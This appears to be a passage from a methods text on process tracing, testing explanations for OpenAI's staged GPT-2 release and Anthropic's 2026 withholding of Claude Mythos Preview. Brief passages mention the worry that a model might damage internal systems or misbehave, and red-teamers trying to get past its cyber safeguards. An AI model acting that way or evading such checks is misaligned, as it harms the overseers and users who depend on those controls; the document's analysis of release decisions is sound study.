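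An investigator who forms and tests an explanation on the same case risks counting the same evidence twice. If the investigator first got the idea that processors were in short supply from an engineer's remark in an interview, testing that idea requires other evidence, which can come from the same launch, such as the company's purchase orders.

### Four tests

Evidence varies greatly in strength. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) describes four tests for judging it, which Collier presents in a version adapted from Andrew Bennett. The tests differ in whether an explanation can survive without the evidence and in how hard it would be to explain the evidence any other way. The examples below all concern the claim that danger caused the laboratory to postpone its launch.

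A straw-in-the-wind test is the weakest kind. Suppose the company advertised for three network-security specialists in February. This makes the danger explanation slightly more likely, but a growing company might have hired them anyway. If the company had not advertised, the explanation would be slightly less likely. Neither result is decisive, but several results that support the same explanation can together be stronger evidence.

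A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to stay in contention. If danger caused the postponement, the people who postponed the launch must have known about the break-ins at the time. Suppose an email shows that the chief executive received the testers' report two days before the postponement. The explanation passes, but the email doesn't prove it, because executives receive many reports that they don't act on. If the testers saw no break-ins until after the postponement, the explanation fails and the investigator has to drop or revise it.

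Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing it barely weakens the explanation. Suppose that on the day of the postponement the chief executive wrote to the head of sales that the processors were ready and that only the break-ins were preventing a Monday launch. Finding this message would strongly support the explanation, because the message would be hard to account for if the danger had played no part. Its absence would matter little, because executives seldom write down their reasons so explicitly.

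A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Suppose the company's software prevents a model's launch until every department has cleared it, and logs each department's decision. On the planned launch date in March, the infrastructure team had cleared the model and only the security testers had blocked it. This supports the danger explanation and rules out a shortage of processors. If the testers had cleared the model and the infrastructure team had blocked it, the danger explanation would be ruled out instead. Evidence this strong is rare, and even here someone on the infrastructure team might have cleared the model without checking.

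In practice the boundaries between these tests are blurred, so some researchers prefer to express them in numbers. People who make different assumptions can also treat the same evidence as different tests. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer is killed by a savage blow to the head. One suspect is a timid man. If we assume that a timid man could never strike such a blow, he fails a hoop test and we can rule him out. If we think it merely unlikely, his timidity is a straw-in-the-wind test and he remains a suspect. An investigator studying an AI laboratory makes similar assumptions about how executives behave, and should state them.

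In "Silver Blaze", Holmes can clear the human suspects and conclude that the horse kicked the trainer because the trainer died of one blow, which only one suspect can have struck. But a company can postpone a launch because of both danger and a shortage of processors, so evidence for one reason doesn't rule out the other. To use elimination, the investigator has to state the explanations so that they conflict. For instance, "the break-ins alone would have been enough to stop the March launch" conflicts with "the company would have launched in March if it had had the processors".

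### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 117 million in the previous GPT model. Given two sentences of a made-up news story about English-speaking unicorns, the largest version could continue for several paragraphs, inventing a biologist called Jorge Pérez. AI researchers normally published such models in full alongside their papers, but OpenAI at first released only the smallest version of GPT-2, citing concern about malicious uses.

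In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane studied this decision as part of a wider inquiry into how AI researchers share their work. He conducted 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021, and gave most of them pseudonyms. Most of the following timeline comes from his chapter on GPT-2 and OpenAI's own posts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Academics and OpenAI staff publish *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI adopts a charter that foresees less open publication. |
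| Late 2018 | OpenAI staff try out GPT-2 while it is still in training. |
| 29 January 2019 | Google researchers publish a post about a related system, Transformer-XL. |
| 14 February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases the version with 117 million parameters. It withholds versions with 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion. |
| May 2019 | OpenAI calls its policy "staged release", releases the 345-million version and offers the larger ones to selected researchers. |
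| 20 August 2019 | OpenAI releases the second-largest version, which it now counts as having 774 million parameters. |
| 22 August 2019 | Two students at Brown University release their own copy of the largest version. |
| September 2019 | Salesforce releases a similar model with 1.6 billion parameters. |
| 5 November 2019 | OpenAI releases the largest version. |

In February, OpenAI said that it was releasing a small version of GPT-2 as an experiment and would discuss the strategy again in six months. It did not say that it would release the model in stages, although the case is commonly described that way. The term "staged release" appeared in May. OpenAI may have intended further stages from the start, but an explanation of the February decision only has to account for why the company withheld the larger versions that day, not for the whole programme.

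People have offered three main explanations. OpenAI may have feared misuse of the model, wanted to set a precedent for more cautious publication, or wanted publicity.

### Did OpenAI fear misuse?

If fear of misuse caused the decision, somebody at OpenAI must have voiced it before February 2019. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said that staff experimenting with GPT-2 in 2018 began to ask whether they had made "deep fakes for text", and that many people were worried. Around December or January, Cameron used the model to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted samples on the company's Slack, noting which ones the model had produced at the first attempt, and recalled that his colleagues became much more alarmed.

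So the misuse explanation passes this hoop test if Cameron's memory is accurate. The Slack messages themselves would be better evidence because they would carry dates. Cameron also recalled that some people had told him not to release the model before the American midterm elections in November 2018. Concern about the elections could explain why OpenAI didn't release GPT-2 in October, but not why it withheld the larger versions in February, three months after the vote.

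The explanation also needs to specify the misuse. GPT-2, like other language models, could help governments monitor what people write. But Shevlane points out that Google's BERT, which anyone could already download, was about as good at such tasks, so withholding GPT-2 for that reason would have achieved little. GPT-2 was ahead of other models at writing long, coherent text, and OpenAI's announcement focused on that capability.

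If OpenAI feared misuse, we would also expect it to have looked for misuse afterward, and it did. It monitored how people used the smaller versions and arranged for four outside groups to study disinformation, use by terrorists and extremists, bias, and the detection of machine-written text. But Cameron also said that in April 2019, two months after OpenAI announced its decision, a colleague alarmed him by pointing out that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about release. This suggests that what the model wrote had worried OpenAI's staff, but that they acted without first assessing the risk thoroughly. OpenAI also said in its February announcement that it was not sure it had made the right decision, which is consistent with this interpretation.

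Connor Leahy's account gives some evidence of what OpenAI said in private. In June 2019 Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied the largest version and would release it unless somebody changed his mind. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, spoke to him by Skype the next day. According to Leahy, Clark went into more detail about misuse than the public announcement had, using the example of Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. This is straw-in-the-wind evidence for the misuse explanation. Clark's private argument matched the public one, but he was also trying to persuade Leahy and would have chosen whatever argument he thought would work.

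Many critics thought that the danger was slight or that withholding was pointless. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8, and added, "So it's dangerous now." An assistant professor at New York University said that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. Even if the critics were right that OpenAI had a poor reason for withholding the model, their arguments don't show that it had a different one, because people often act on poor reasons.

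### Did it want to set a precedent?

The idea of withholding research predated the GPT-2 decision. The 2018 report on malicious use raised the question of whether researchers should sometimes withhold or delay publication for security reasons. Soon afterwards, OpenAI wrote in its charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". One of the report's authors, who worked at OpenAI, told Shevlane that it was easy to talk about publication norms and harder to do something about them. The precedent explanation therefore passes a hoop test, because the people involved wanted to change the norms before they had to decide about GPT-2. However, the charter doesn't favour the precedent explanation over the misuse explanation, since people who feared misuse would have written the same sentence.

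Cameron's account is stronger evidence. He said that OpenAI wanted to withhold the model because of potential malicious use, but that withholding it was "also a symbolic thing". He argued that if the field did not start to change its habits while the stakes were low, it wouldn't be ready to change them five years later, when it mattered. Robin, a member of OpenAI's policy team, agreed that the decision was partly symbolic.

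These statements come close to a smoking gun. By admitting that the decision was partly symbolic, Cameron and Robin gave some support to critics who said GPT-2 was not dangerous. But wanting to prepare the world for more dangerous models is a flattering motive, and Cameron gave at least part of his account in 2020 or later, when language models had become much more powerful and the decision looked more far-sighted. Hindsight can't explain the February 2019 announcement, though, in which OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said that the AI community would eventually need to tackle publication norms. Together, the announcement and the interviews make it very likely that setting a precedent was one of OpenAI's reasons.

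Shevlane found another cause that few outsiders would have guessed. Google's post of 29 January listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of Transformer-XL. Cameron and others at OpenAI read it and concluded that Google was about to publish similar work without discussing the risks. Cameron remembered thinking, "We should try and frame this." OpenAI could only set a precedent with GPT-2 if it acted before Google did, because there is no point in withholding something another company has already released.

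This may explain the timing, as OpenAI announced GPT-2 sixteen days after Google's post. But the idea comes from Cameron's interview, so testing it requires other evidence, such as when OpenAI chose the date. If staff settled on 14 February before they read Google's post, the post can't be the reason for the date, although it might still have affected what they wrote.

### Did it want publicity?

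OpenAI briefed a few journalists before the announcement, and some of them tried the model before outside researchers could. "You are using media to hype up your language model," one AI researcher tweeted. In 2019 OpenAI was also raising money and ceasing to be purely non-profit, so it had something to gain from looking powerful.

The briefings are weak evidence, a "straw in the wind", for the publicity explanation, because a company seeking attention would have briefed journalists, but so would one trying to set a precedent or warn the public. Shevlane saw starting a debate as a key aim of the release and asked Robin who needed to take part. Robin replied that AI researchers were key to settling how to publish, but that it was not clear they were the people who needed to solve the problem of misuse. A quiet announcement at a scientific conference would have reached few people outside the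 field.

The accusation of hype is not much evidence either, because OpenAI would probably have faced it whether or not it was sincere. As Shevlane explains, a laboratory can't say its model creates a new risk without implying that the model can do something new. Researchers compete for credit, and many already thought company laboratories received more than their share, so they heard the warning as a boast.

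A smoking gun for this explanation would be an email, written before the decision, in which somebody recommended withholding the model because doing so would bring more coverage. The thesis contains no such email, but one may still exist, since Shevlane says he lacked unfettered access to OpenAI's internal affairs and paid them little attention.

OpenAI's later behaviour is evidence that publicity was not the only cause. The company had ample publicity by the end of February, but it then spent months studying misuse, drawing up agreements with outside researchers and talking to people who had copied the model. Cameron also said that OpenAI had known how badly people would react to the decision. He may have meant only researchers, however, and a decision that annoyed them could still have impressed investors.

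Leahy had at first suspected a different commercial motive, that OpenAI was hoarding the model out of greed. This fits poorly with OpenAI's decision to give away the largest version in November. The first model the company sold was GPT-3, in 2020.

The evidence best supports a combination of two motives, fear of misuse and the wish to set a precedent. Fear of misuse explains why OpenAI withheld GPT-2 when it had released the previous GPT model in 2018. The wish to set a precedent explains why it acted on a fear it had barely investigated, and why it announced the decision instead of quietly keeping the model back. A desire for publicity may have influenced how OpenAI made the announcement, but there is no good evidence that it affected the decision to withhold. It is unclear whether fear of misuse would have been enough by itself. Shevlane describes GPT-2 as a problem that needed a solution,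 and caution about release as an existing idea that needed a case to apply to.

### Why did it release the largest version in November?

The November release was a separate decision, so it needs its own explanation. OpenAI may have stopped worrying. At the time, it published *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, whose first author, Irene Solaiman, later proposed the gradient of release. Shevlane describes the report as cautiously optimistic and says it found that the feared surge of machine-written disinformation had not yet appeared on public platforms.

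Another possibility is that copies of GPT-2 had made withholding pointless. In late May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model built to write fake news. They held back the largest version from the public but gave it to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, thought OpenAI was wrong to keep researchers out, because researchers needed to study such models to find defences. Grover could be adapted to detect the articles it wrote.

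Leahy never released his copy. Clark's arguments about misuse did not fully convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, then told him that GPT-2 would do little harm, but that the precedent mattered because laboratories should feel able to take their time over more dangerous models in future. Leahy changed his mind at once. His copy also turned out to be much weaker than he had thought.

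The students at Brown, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did release theirs. In tests it generally scored slightly below OpenAI's largest version and above the second-largest. Like Leahy and the Grover team, they used Google's cloud computers, and Google gave them the computing time free. Gokaslan believed Google wanted to show off its hardware, which was then by far the easiest to use for training such models. The students used about $500,000 worth of computing time, but he thought a patient person could have trained the model for less than $10,000. Salesforce's model and the largest version of Grover followed in September.

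Cameron acknowledged that the spread of similar models contributed to the November decision. This is good evidence because he was admitting that outside events had made OpenAI's policy partly obsolete. But the similar models probably weren't the whole cause. OpenAI waited almost eleven weeks after the students' release, and a company that cared only about keeping the capability out of circulation would have had little reason to wait after September.

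A third possibility is that OpenAI was following a schedule. It released versions in February, May, August and November, about three months apart. The regular spacing is weak evidence for this, and an internal plan from before 22 August would be a much better test. If the plan already gave November as the date for the largest version, the copies probably didn't change the timing. If it gave a date in 2020, or no date, they probably did.

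### Objections to process tracing

As critics of process tracing point out, a chain of steps is never complete, because an investigator can always divide each step into smaller ones. For example, there must have been meetings between Cameron's Slack messages and OpenAI's announcement, and conversations before those meetings. But the investigator needs detail only where the rival explanations differ. All three explanations of the February decision are compatible with Cameron generating fake news in an airport, so more detail about that episode would not help choose between them. They differ on what people said when they decided to withhold the model, so the minutes of that meeting would be more useful than many more stories about alarming samples.

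A fluent story can also hide gaps. In the account above, OpenAI's staff try out the model, become alarmed, read Google's post and make an announcement, but the account leaves out the decision itself. The thesis provides recollections of the finding and the internal discussion, and OpenAI published the announcement. But we don't know who recommended withholding the larger versions, who approved it, who objected or what else they considered, and these are the steps where the explanations differ most. Listing each step beside its evidence makes the gaps visible and shows how much of the explanation is inference.

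Investigators also tend to stop searching once they are satisfied. Someone who distrusts OpenAI may stop after finding the press briefings, and someone who trusts it may stop after hearing about the Slack messages. It helps to list in advance the evidence each explanation would leave if it were true, search for all of it with equal effort, and report what didn't turn up. It is reasonable to stop looking for one kind of evidence when new examples only repeat the old ones. A fifth member of OpenAI's policy team would probably say much the same as the first four, so it would be better to talk to someone from the communications or finance staff. By this standard, the investigation of GPT-2 is unfinished, because nobody has tested the publicity explanation as thoroughly as the other two.

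Finally, an explanation of one decision may not apply to any other. In the months after OpenAI's decision on GPT-2, several companies withheld similar models for reasons that differed from OpenAI's. AI21, an Israeli company, thought the risk of fake news was exaggerated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for its colleagues there. Someone at Hugging Face, which made a conversational AI system at the time, told Shevlane that releasing a large copy would have been unfair to OpenAI because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from its work. NVIDIA published the code for a model with 8.3 billion parameters but not the model itself, and Cameron said the company wanted to avoid bad press.

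A single case can still refute a sweeping claim, as AI21's decision refutes the claim that companies withhold models only when they think them dangerous. A single case can also suggest what to look for elsewhere. Before the interviews about GPT-2, few people would have thought to check whether a rival had published something similar two weeks before an announcement, but this is easy to check for any later release.

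## Why did Anthropic withhold Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to date, and said it would not make the model generally available. It gave access through Project Glasswing to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. On 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with the cybersecurity abilities blocked. The question is why Anthropic withheld Mythos in April instead of releasing it then with similar blocks.

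Anthropic says it withheld the model because it was too good at breaking into software. Others have suggested that the model was too expensive to serve or needed more processors than Anthropic had, that Anthropic didn't want rivals to train their own models on the model's answers, or that the company wanted publicity and better relations with the US government.

In the table below, "documented" means Anthropic recorded or confirmed the step at the time. "Reported" means the step comes from journalists' accounts of what named people did or said. "Inferred" means the step follows from other evidence.

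| Date in 2026 | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic reviews an early version for 24 hours before wide internal use | Documented |
| 24 February | Staff get access to the early version | Documented |
| Late February | Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, tests it and reportedly writes a note against releasing it yet | Reported; exact dates inferred |
| By 26 March | A few outside customers try the model | Documented |
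| 26 March | The press reports a leaked draft of the announcement | Documented |
| Before 7 April | Anthropic settles on a release limited to defenders | Reported; date inferred |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing | Documented |
| 28 May | Anthropic says a wide release of similar models is weeks away | Documented |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations are offered access | Documented |
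| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | Documented |

### From the first tests to the announcement

The 24-hour review was the first of its kind at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, early signs in training had pointed to very strong general capabilities, and the company wanted assurance that the model would not damage its internal systems. The review is therefore evidence that people at Anthropic worried very early about what the model might do by itself, but not that they were already worried about hackers.

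That worry seems to have come soon afterwards. Anthropic pays Carlini to find out whether hackers could use its models for espionage, theft or sabotage. In February, while in Bali for a wedding, he stepped away between events to test Mythos and was staggered by it, according to Bloomberg's account, whose opening lines appear in OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*. He reportedly wrote a note advising against releasing it yet. If he began after staff got access on 24 February, he was testing it about a month before the public knew it existed.

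The reporter Margi Murphy recounted the story in Bloomberg's podcast *An AI So Powerful Anthropic Kept It From the Public* (23 April 2026). According to its summary, Anthropic realised how powerful the model was and then moved to keep it from the public. By the time of the podcast, Anthropic wanted people to believe the danger was real, so a dated copy of Carlini's note would be better evidence.

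Anthropic's draft blog post about Mythos leaked before the announcement. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left the draft in a publicly searchable data store. In it, Anthropic wrote that the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks and that the company would give organisations early access so they could strengthen their software first. A spokesperson confirmed that a small group of customers was already testing the model.

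Anthropic probably did not stage the leak. The store contained close to 3,000 unpublished files, including plans for a private retreat for European chief executives and an item whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. A company staging a leak would probably have left those out.

Anthropic's plan seems to have become stricter between the draft and the announcement. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos with dramatically higher scores*, the drafts said Anthropic would gradually expand access through the Claude API. By 7 April, Anthropic was withholding the model from the public until it had better safeguards. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, explained the decision in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. He said Anthropic had been testing the model internally and with an even smaller group of outsiders,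 and that their feedback was "overwhelmingly clear" before "we decided to launch it this way".

Graham also said that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available. If that is right, the company didn't cancel a scheduled launch, and the question is why it chose a narrow release over a gradual one. The leak may have contributed, because gradually opening the API to paying customers could have looked reckless once newspapers had described the danger. But this is an inference, and Anthropic may instead have described the same plan in two different ways.

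### What the system card rules out

Anthropic gives slightly different reasons for the decision in different parts of the system card. In the abstract, it cites the large increase in the model's capabilities overall, but in the introduction it says the decision was "largely due to" the model's cybersecurity skills. In section 1.2, on the release decision, it describes a striking leap in those skills and says it therefore decided to release the model to a small number of partners to prioritise cyber defence. In section 3.1, which introduces the cyber tests, it also gives the improvement in those skills as the reason. The word "largely" leaves room for other reasons, but Anthropic doesn't name any in these passages.

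Anthropic adds in a footnote to section 1.2 that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". This rules out the simplest explanation based on organisational routine, in which a test result crosses a threshold, the company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards, and the launch stops. Consistent with the footnote, Anthropic also judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone.

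The footnote is more believable than most company statements about motives, because Anthropic would have gained from presenting the decision as a result of its safety policy but said that it was not.

The footnote leaves other reasons open, however. Even when its policy would allow a release, a company can withhold a model because of hacking, cost, competition or anything else. The footnote also doesn't cover Anthropic's other rules. For regulatory purposes, the company has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, in which a catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths from one incident or $1 billion in damage. A large cyberattack could do that much damage. Anthropic doesn't say in section 1.2 whether this framework affected the decision.

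It is also unclear why the Responsible Scaling Policy didn't apply. Anthropic adopted the third version of the policy in February, the month in which its staff began using Mythos. *Claude Mythos the System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that cyber risk is not a major category in that version, although the company already knew about the model. The post suggests that leaving it out may have been a mistake, or that Anthropic may have realised it couldn't responsibly release such models under current conditions and decided to handle the problem through Project Glasswing instead of the policy. In the second case the footnote would be true but misleading, because the policy would have imposed no requirement only because Anthropic had left the relevant one out. Drafts of the policy from January and February could show which explanation is right.

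Either way, that policy had no published threshold for cyber capability that outsiders could use to check the decision. The people in charge used their judgement, so to explain the decision we have to look at what they knew and did.

Another possible safety explanation is that Anthropic feared the model would misbehave, but this seems unlikely to have been its main reason. In the system card, the company calls Mythos its best-aligned model by essentially all its measures, but adds that the rare exceptions can be very concerning in a model this capable. Anthropic also wrote in a risk report that its staff used the model heavily for coding and other work. It would have been less likely to allow this use on its own systems if misbehaviour had been its main fear.

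### The danger of cyberattacks

If the danger of hacking caused the decision, Anthropic must have known about it before settling on the narrow release. The leaked draft shows that it did, so the explanation passes this hoop test. The draft also rules out that Anthropic thought of the danger only after the leak.

Carlini's note, if the reports of it are accurate, is close to conclusive evidence that concern about hacking influenced the decision. It would be strange for a researcher to advise colleagues to wait because of hacking if hacking had no part in it. But Carlini's job is to raise alarms, and companies sometimes overrule people in that role. The note would be stronger evidence if a reply from somebody in charge showed that it had changed the plan. His public remarks are weaker evidence. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) quotes him on the unusual number of bugs he found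 in a couple of weeks with the model, which shows that he was impressed but doesn't show that anyone followed his advice.

The choice of partners is also evidence of a security motive. Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, only for cybersecurity work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) says the purpose was to let software makers test the model against their own products. A company that was merely short of processors would also have limited the number of customers, but it would have earned more by selling its capacity to the highest bidders for any kind of work.

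When Anthropic first previewed the model in April, it also said that broader access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In the system card, it said that in generally available models it planned to block prohibited uses, such as making computer worms, and, in many or most cases, other requests with a high risk of harm. Fable 5 fits this plan. It does not respond to certain queries about cybersecurity and biology, which a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

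The most informative evidence is Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards removed. Anthropic introduced both on the same day but put only Fable 5 on general sale. Axios reported that the company was working on a programme to offer Mythos 5 to more vetted users but had no clear timeline. Since the two are the same model, they should cost about the same to run, and rivals could learn much the same from their answers on most subjects. Concern about misuse easily explains why Anthropic restricted only the version with fewer safeguards, whereas a shortage of processors does not.

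However, this comparison is about June, when Anthropic was willing to sell a model with safeguards. In April, it might have withheld even a perfectly safe model because it lacked capacity. To explain the April decision, we need to know whether the public got access because the safeguards were ready.

The dates are consistent with this. On 28 May, Anthropic said it had made "swift progress" on stronger safeguards and planned a wide release in the coming weeks (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks*, 2026). Before releasing Fable 5, it had hackers try to get past the safeguards, and it told the press that none had succeeded (Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*). But Anthropic is our only source for when the safeguards became good enough.

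The safety explanation also leaves open why Anthropic didn't release the model beyond Project Glasswing's partners in April, with its cyber classifiers set to block requests from other users. The classifiers already watched for three kinds of cyber requests, from clearly prohibited ones to usually harmless ones. Anthropic didn't use them to block the partners, because defenders need to make such requests. The classifiers may have missed too many attacks or blocked too much ordinary programming. A large drop in their error rates between April and June would support Anthropic's account, while little change would mean that something else probably held up the release.

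On 21 October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were in place. He said the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*). He was replying to a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, with a list of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large.

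There are 105 days from 24 February to 9 June, but Anthropic would have spent some of that time testing and finishing any new model, so the 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 may be a fairer measure of the delay. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei also pointed out that people could suggest ulterior motives for each of the nine decisions. Zvi rejects the idea of nefarious schemes, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's decisions in several cases.

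### Cost and computing capacity

The best evidence for a different explanation, cost, is in the same leaked draft. Anthropic wrote that the model was "very expensive for us to serve" and would be very expensive for customers too. It said it was working to make the model "much more efficient before any general release", as The Decoder reported.

Anthropic's draft post is close to conclusive evidence that cost was one of the obstacles to a general release. Anthropic wrote it before the public reaction and had little apparent reason to invent the problem in a post meant to promote the model. However, we can't tell from the draft how efficient Anthropic needed the model to be, or whether it would have released the model at a loss or at a very high price if it had not been worried about hacking.

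OpenAI reportedly told investors that Anthropic was short of computing capacity, and Amodei has denied that this was the reason for withholding Mythos. Neither statement is strong evidence by itself. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for investors and customers, and would have liked this explanation whether or not it was true. Amodei would have denied it in either case, because withholding a model for being dangerous looks better than withholding it for lack of processors. The leaked draft is better evidence than either statement, because Anthropic wrote it and it didn't serve the company's interests.

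High cost and a shortage of capacity are separate problems. A company can cover a high cost by charging more. If it has too few processors, each new user takes capacity from another, although charging more can also help by reducing demand.

Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, which made it the company's most expensive release. Anthropic said customers would still pay less per task because the model performed better. The price shows that Anthropic could sell an expensive model to the public, so cost alone needn't have prevented a release in April at an even higher price. We can't infer from the price whether Mythos had become cheaper to run by June, because prices depend on what customers will pay as well as on the company's costs. Anthropic's internal estimates of the cost per request in March and June would be direct evidence.

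Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in usage credits to the organisations testing Mythos Preview. That is about 0.6% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, which was $16.3 billion according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A company could have enough capacity to serve 40 organisations on this scale but not enough to serve the public, so the credits are not good evidence that Anthropic had the capacity for a public release.

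If a shortage of capacity caused the delay, Anthropic must have had more capacity available in June or expected it soon. This hoop test is easy to pass. In April, Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, starting in May. Between May and October, it made several agreements for processors with SpaceX's AI business. Signing a contract does not make capacity available immediately, and Anthropic expected the full SpaceX capacity only in December, but some of it may have come much earlier.

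The new capacity deals coincided with the work on safeguards, so the date of the public release fits both explanations. The smaller expansion a week earlier is slightly more informative. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported on 2 June that Anthropic was extending access to 150 more organisations. Anthropic had relied on vetting, without any blocking, for its first partners. If it treated the new ones the same way, it didn't have to wait for the public safeguards before admitting them. Growing capacity could explain why the expansion took eight weeks, but so could the time needed to vet the new organisations.

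Events after the release suggest that limited capacity was not the whole explanation. In July, Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions, which Willison attributed to worries about capacity. If he was right, Anthropic had put the model on general sale while processors were still scarce. If it was willing to do that in June, it might have done the same in April, unless the shortage was much worse then.

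### Copying by rivals

If Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone in April, rivals could have collected many of its answers and trained their own models on them. Anthropic also had a lead to protect. Graham told Axios that he expected other companies to take six to 18 months to release models with similar capabilities.

But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop AI models, were among the first companies to receive Mythos Preview. This doesn't quite rule out fear of copying as the explanation, because Anthropic's terms allowed only cybersecurity work, and 40 partners are easier to monitor than millions of customers. Fable 5 is harder to reconcile with that explanation, because from 9 June anyone who paid could collect its answers on most subjects. If Anthropic waited because it feared copying, copying must have become harder or less harmful in the meantime.

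Anthropic may have developed better ways to detect customers who were copying its models, or its lead may have shrunk, leaving it less to lose. Axios reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model in April and planned to offer it to a small set of companies. Constantin reports that by October, Anthropic was saying that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, but that was too late to have influenced the release of Fable 5 four months earlier.

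This explanation passes its first hoop test only if someone at Anthropic raised the danger of copying before 7 April. The leaked draft, as the press described it, is about attackers and costs. A message from March warning that competitors would train on the model's answers would make the explanation much more plausible. Without one, the explanation rests on a motive that almost any AI company has all the time.

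### Publicity and relations with Washington

Anthropic benefited from the announcement. Mint's *The Frankenstein problem is old hat* notes that it brought press coverage "that money just can't buy", and that the company was reportedly in talks to raise $30 billion at a $900 billion valuation. Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus agreed with the AI and security expert Heidy Khlaaf that the model was probably not as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who suspected it was overhyped, because Anthropic had announced a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate.

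In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) considered the limited release to be in many respects the kind of responsible disclosure that researchers had long asked for, but he complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". For example, Anthropic had not said how often Mythos reported a flaw in sound code. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* found that experts agreed that the model's capabilities mattered but didn't all accept the most alarming claims.

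Schneier's criticism is fair, and publishing the rate of false alarms would hardly have helped attackers. But a company may select its most impressive results because it wants customers or because it wants software makers to take the danger seriously. Graham said the security industry needed to understand that such capabilities might come soon. Project Glasswing would not have been much use if nobody had paid attention to it, so we would expect the publicity under the safety explanation too.

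Mint's columnist gives two reasons to doubt that withholding Mythos was mainly a publicity stunt. The first is that Anthropic would have released the model broadly if it had wanted publicity, which is unconvincing because the refusal to release it was what made the news. The second is that Anthropic gave up revenue. That is a better argument, but it depends on how much Mythos Anthropic could have sold in April. If the company didn't have the processors to serve the public, it lost little by waiting, and the decision is little evidence of its sincerity. So we can't judge the publicity explanation properly until we know how much capacity Anthropic had.

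As with GPT-2, the smoking gun would be an internal message recommending the narrow release to get press coverage. The leaked draft doesn't help much, because a draft announcement is itself publicity. It shows what Anthropic planned to tell people in March, but its staff may have said more to one another.

The argument about government relations is similar. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months when it announced Mythos. It briefed the Commerce Department and the government's cybersecurity agency on the model, but a company official wouldn't say whether it had briefed the Pentagon. In late April, Zvi wrote in *AI #165* that Anthropic and the White House seemed likely to start getting along again, "thanks in part to Mythos". Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem* predicted in May that the model's power would help Amodei repair relations with the Trump administration.

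These are effects of having a powerful model, and officials might have wanted access to it even if Anthropic had also sold it to the public. A company worried about cyberattacks would have briefed the same agencies. The government explanation would be much stronger if officials had asked Anthropic to hold Mythos back, or if Anthropic's staff had discussed in advance how a restricted release would please officials. It would also help to know whether Anthropic gave the first briefings before it settled its plan. Any goodwill was limited, as the government had Fable 5 suspended within days of its release.

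Anthropic's plans to sell shares are more relevant to the release of Fable 5 in June than to the withholding of Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) noted that the release of Fable 5 followed just over a week later. A company preparing to list its shares would want its best model on sale, which might have encouraged Anthropic to hurry, but it had already said on 28 May that the release was weeks away. In April, the same motive would have been a reason to release Mythos sooner.

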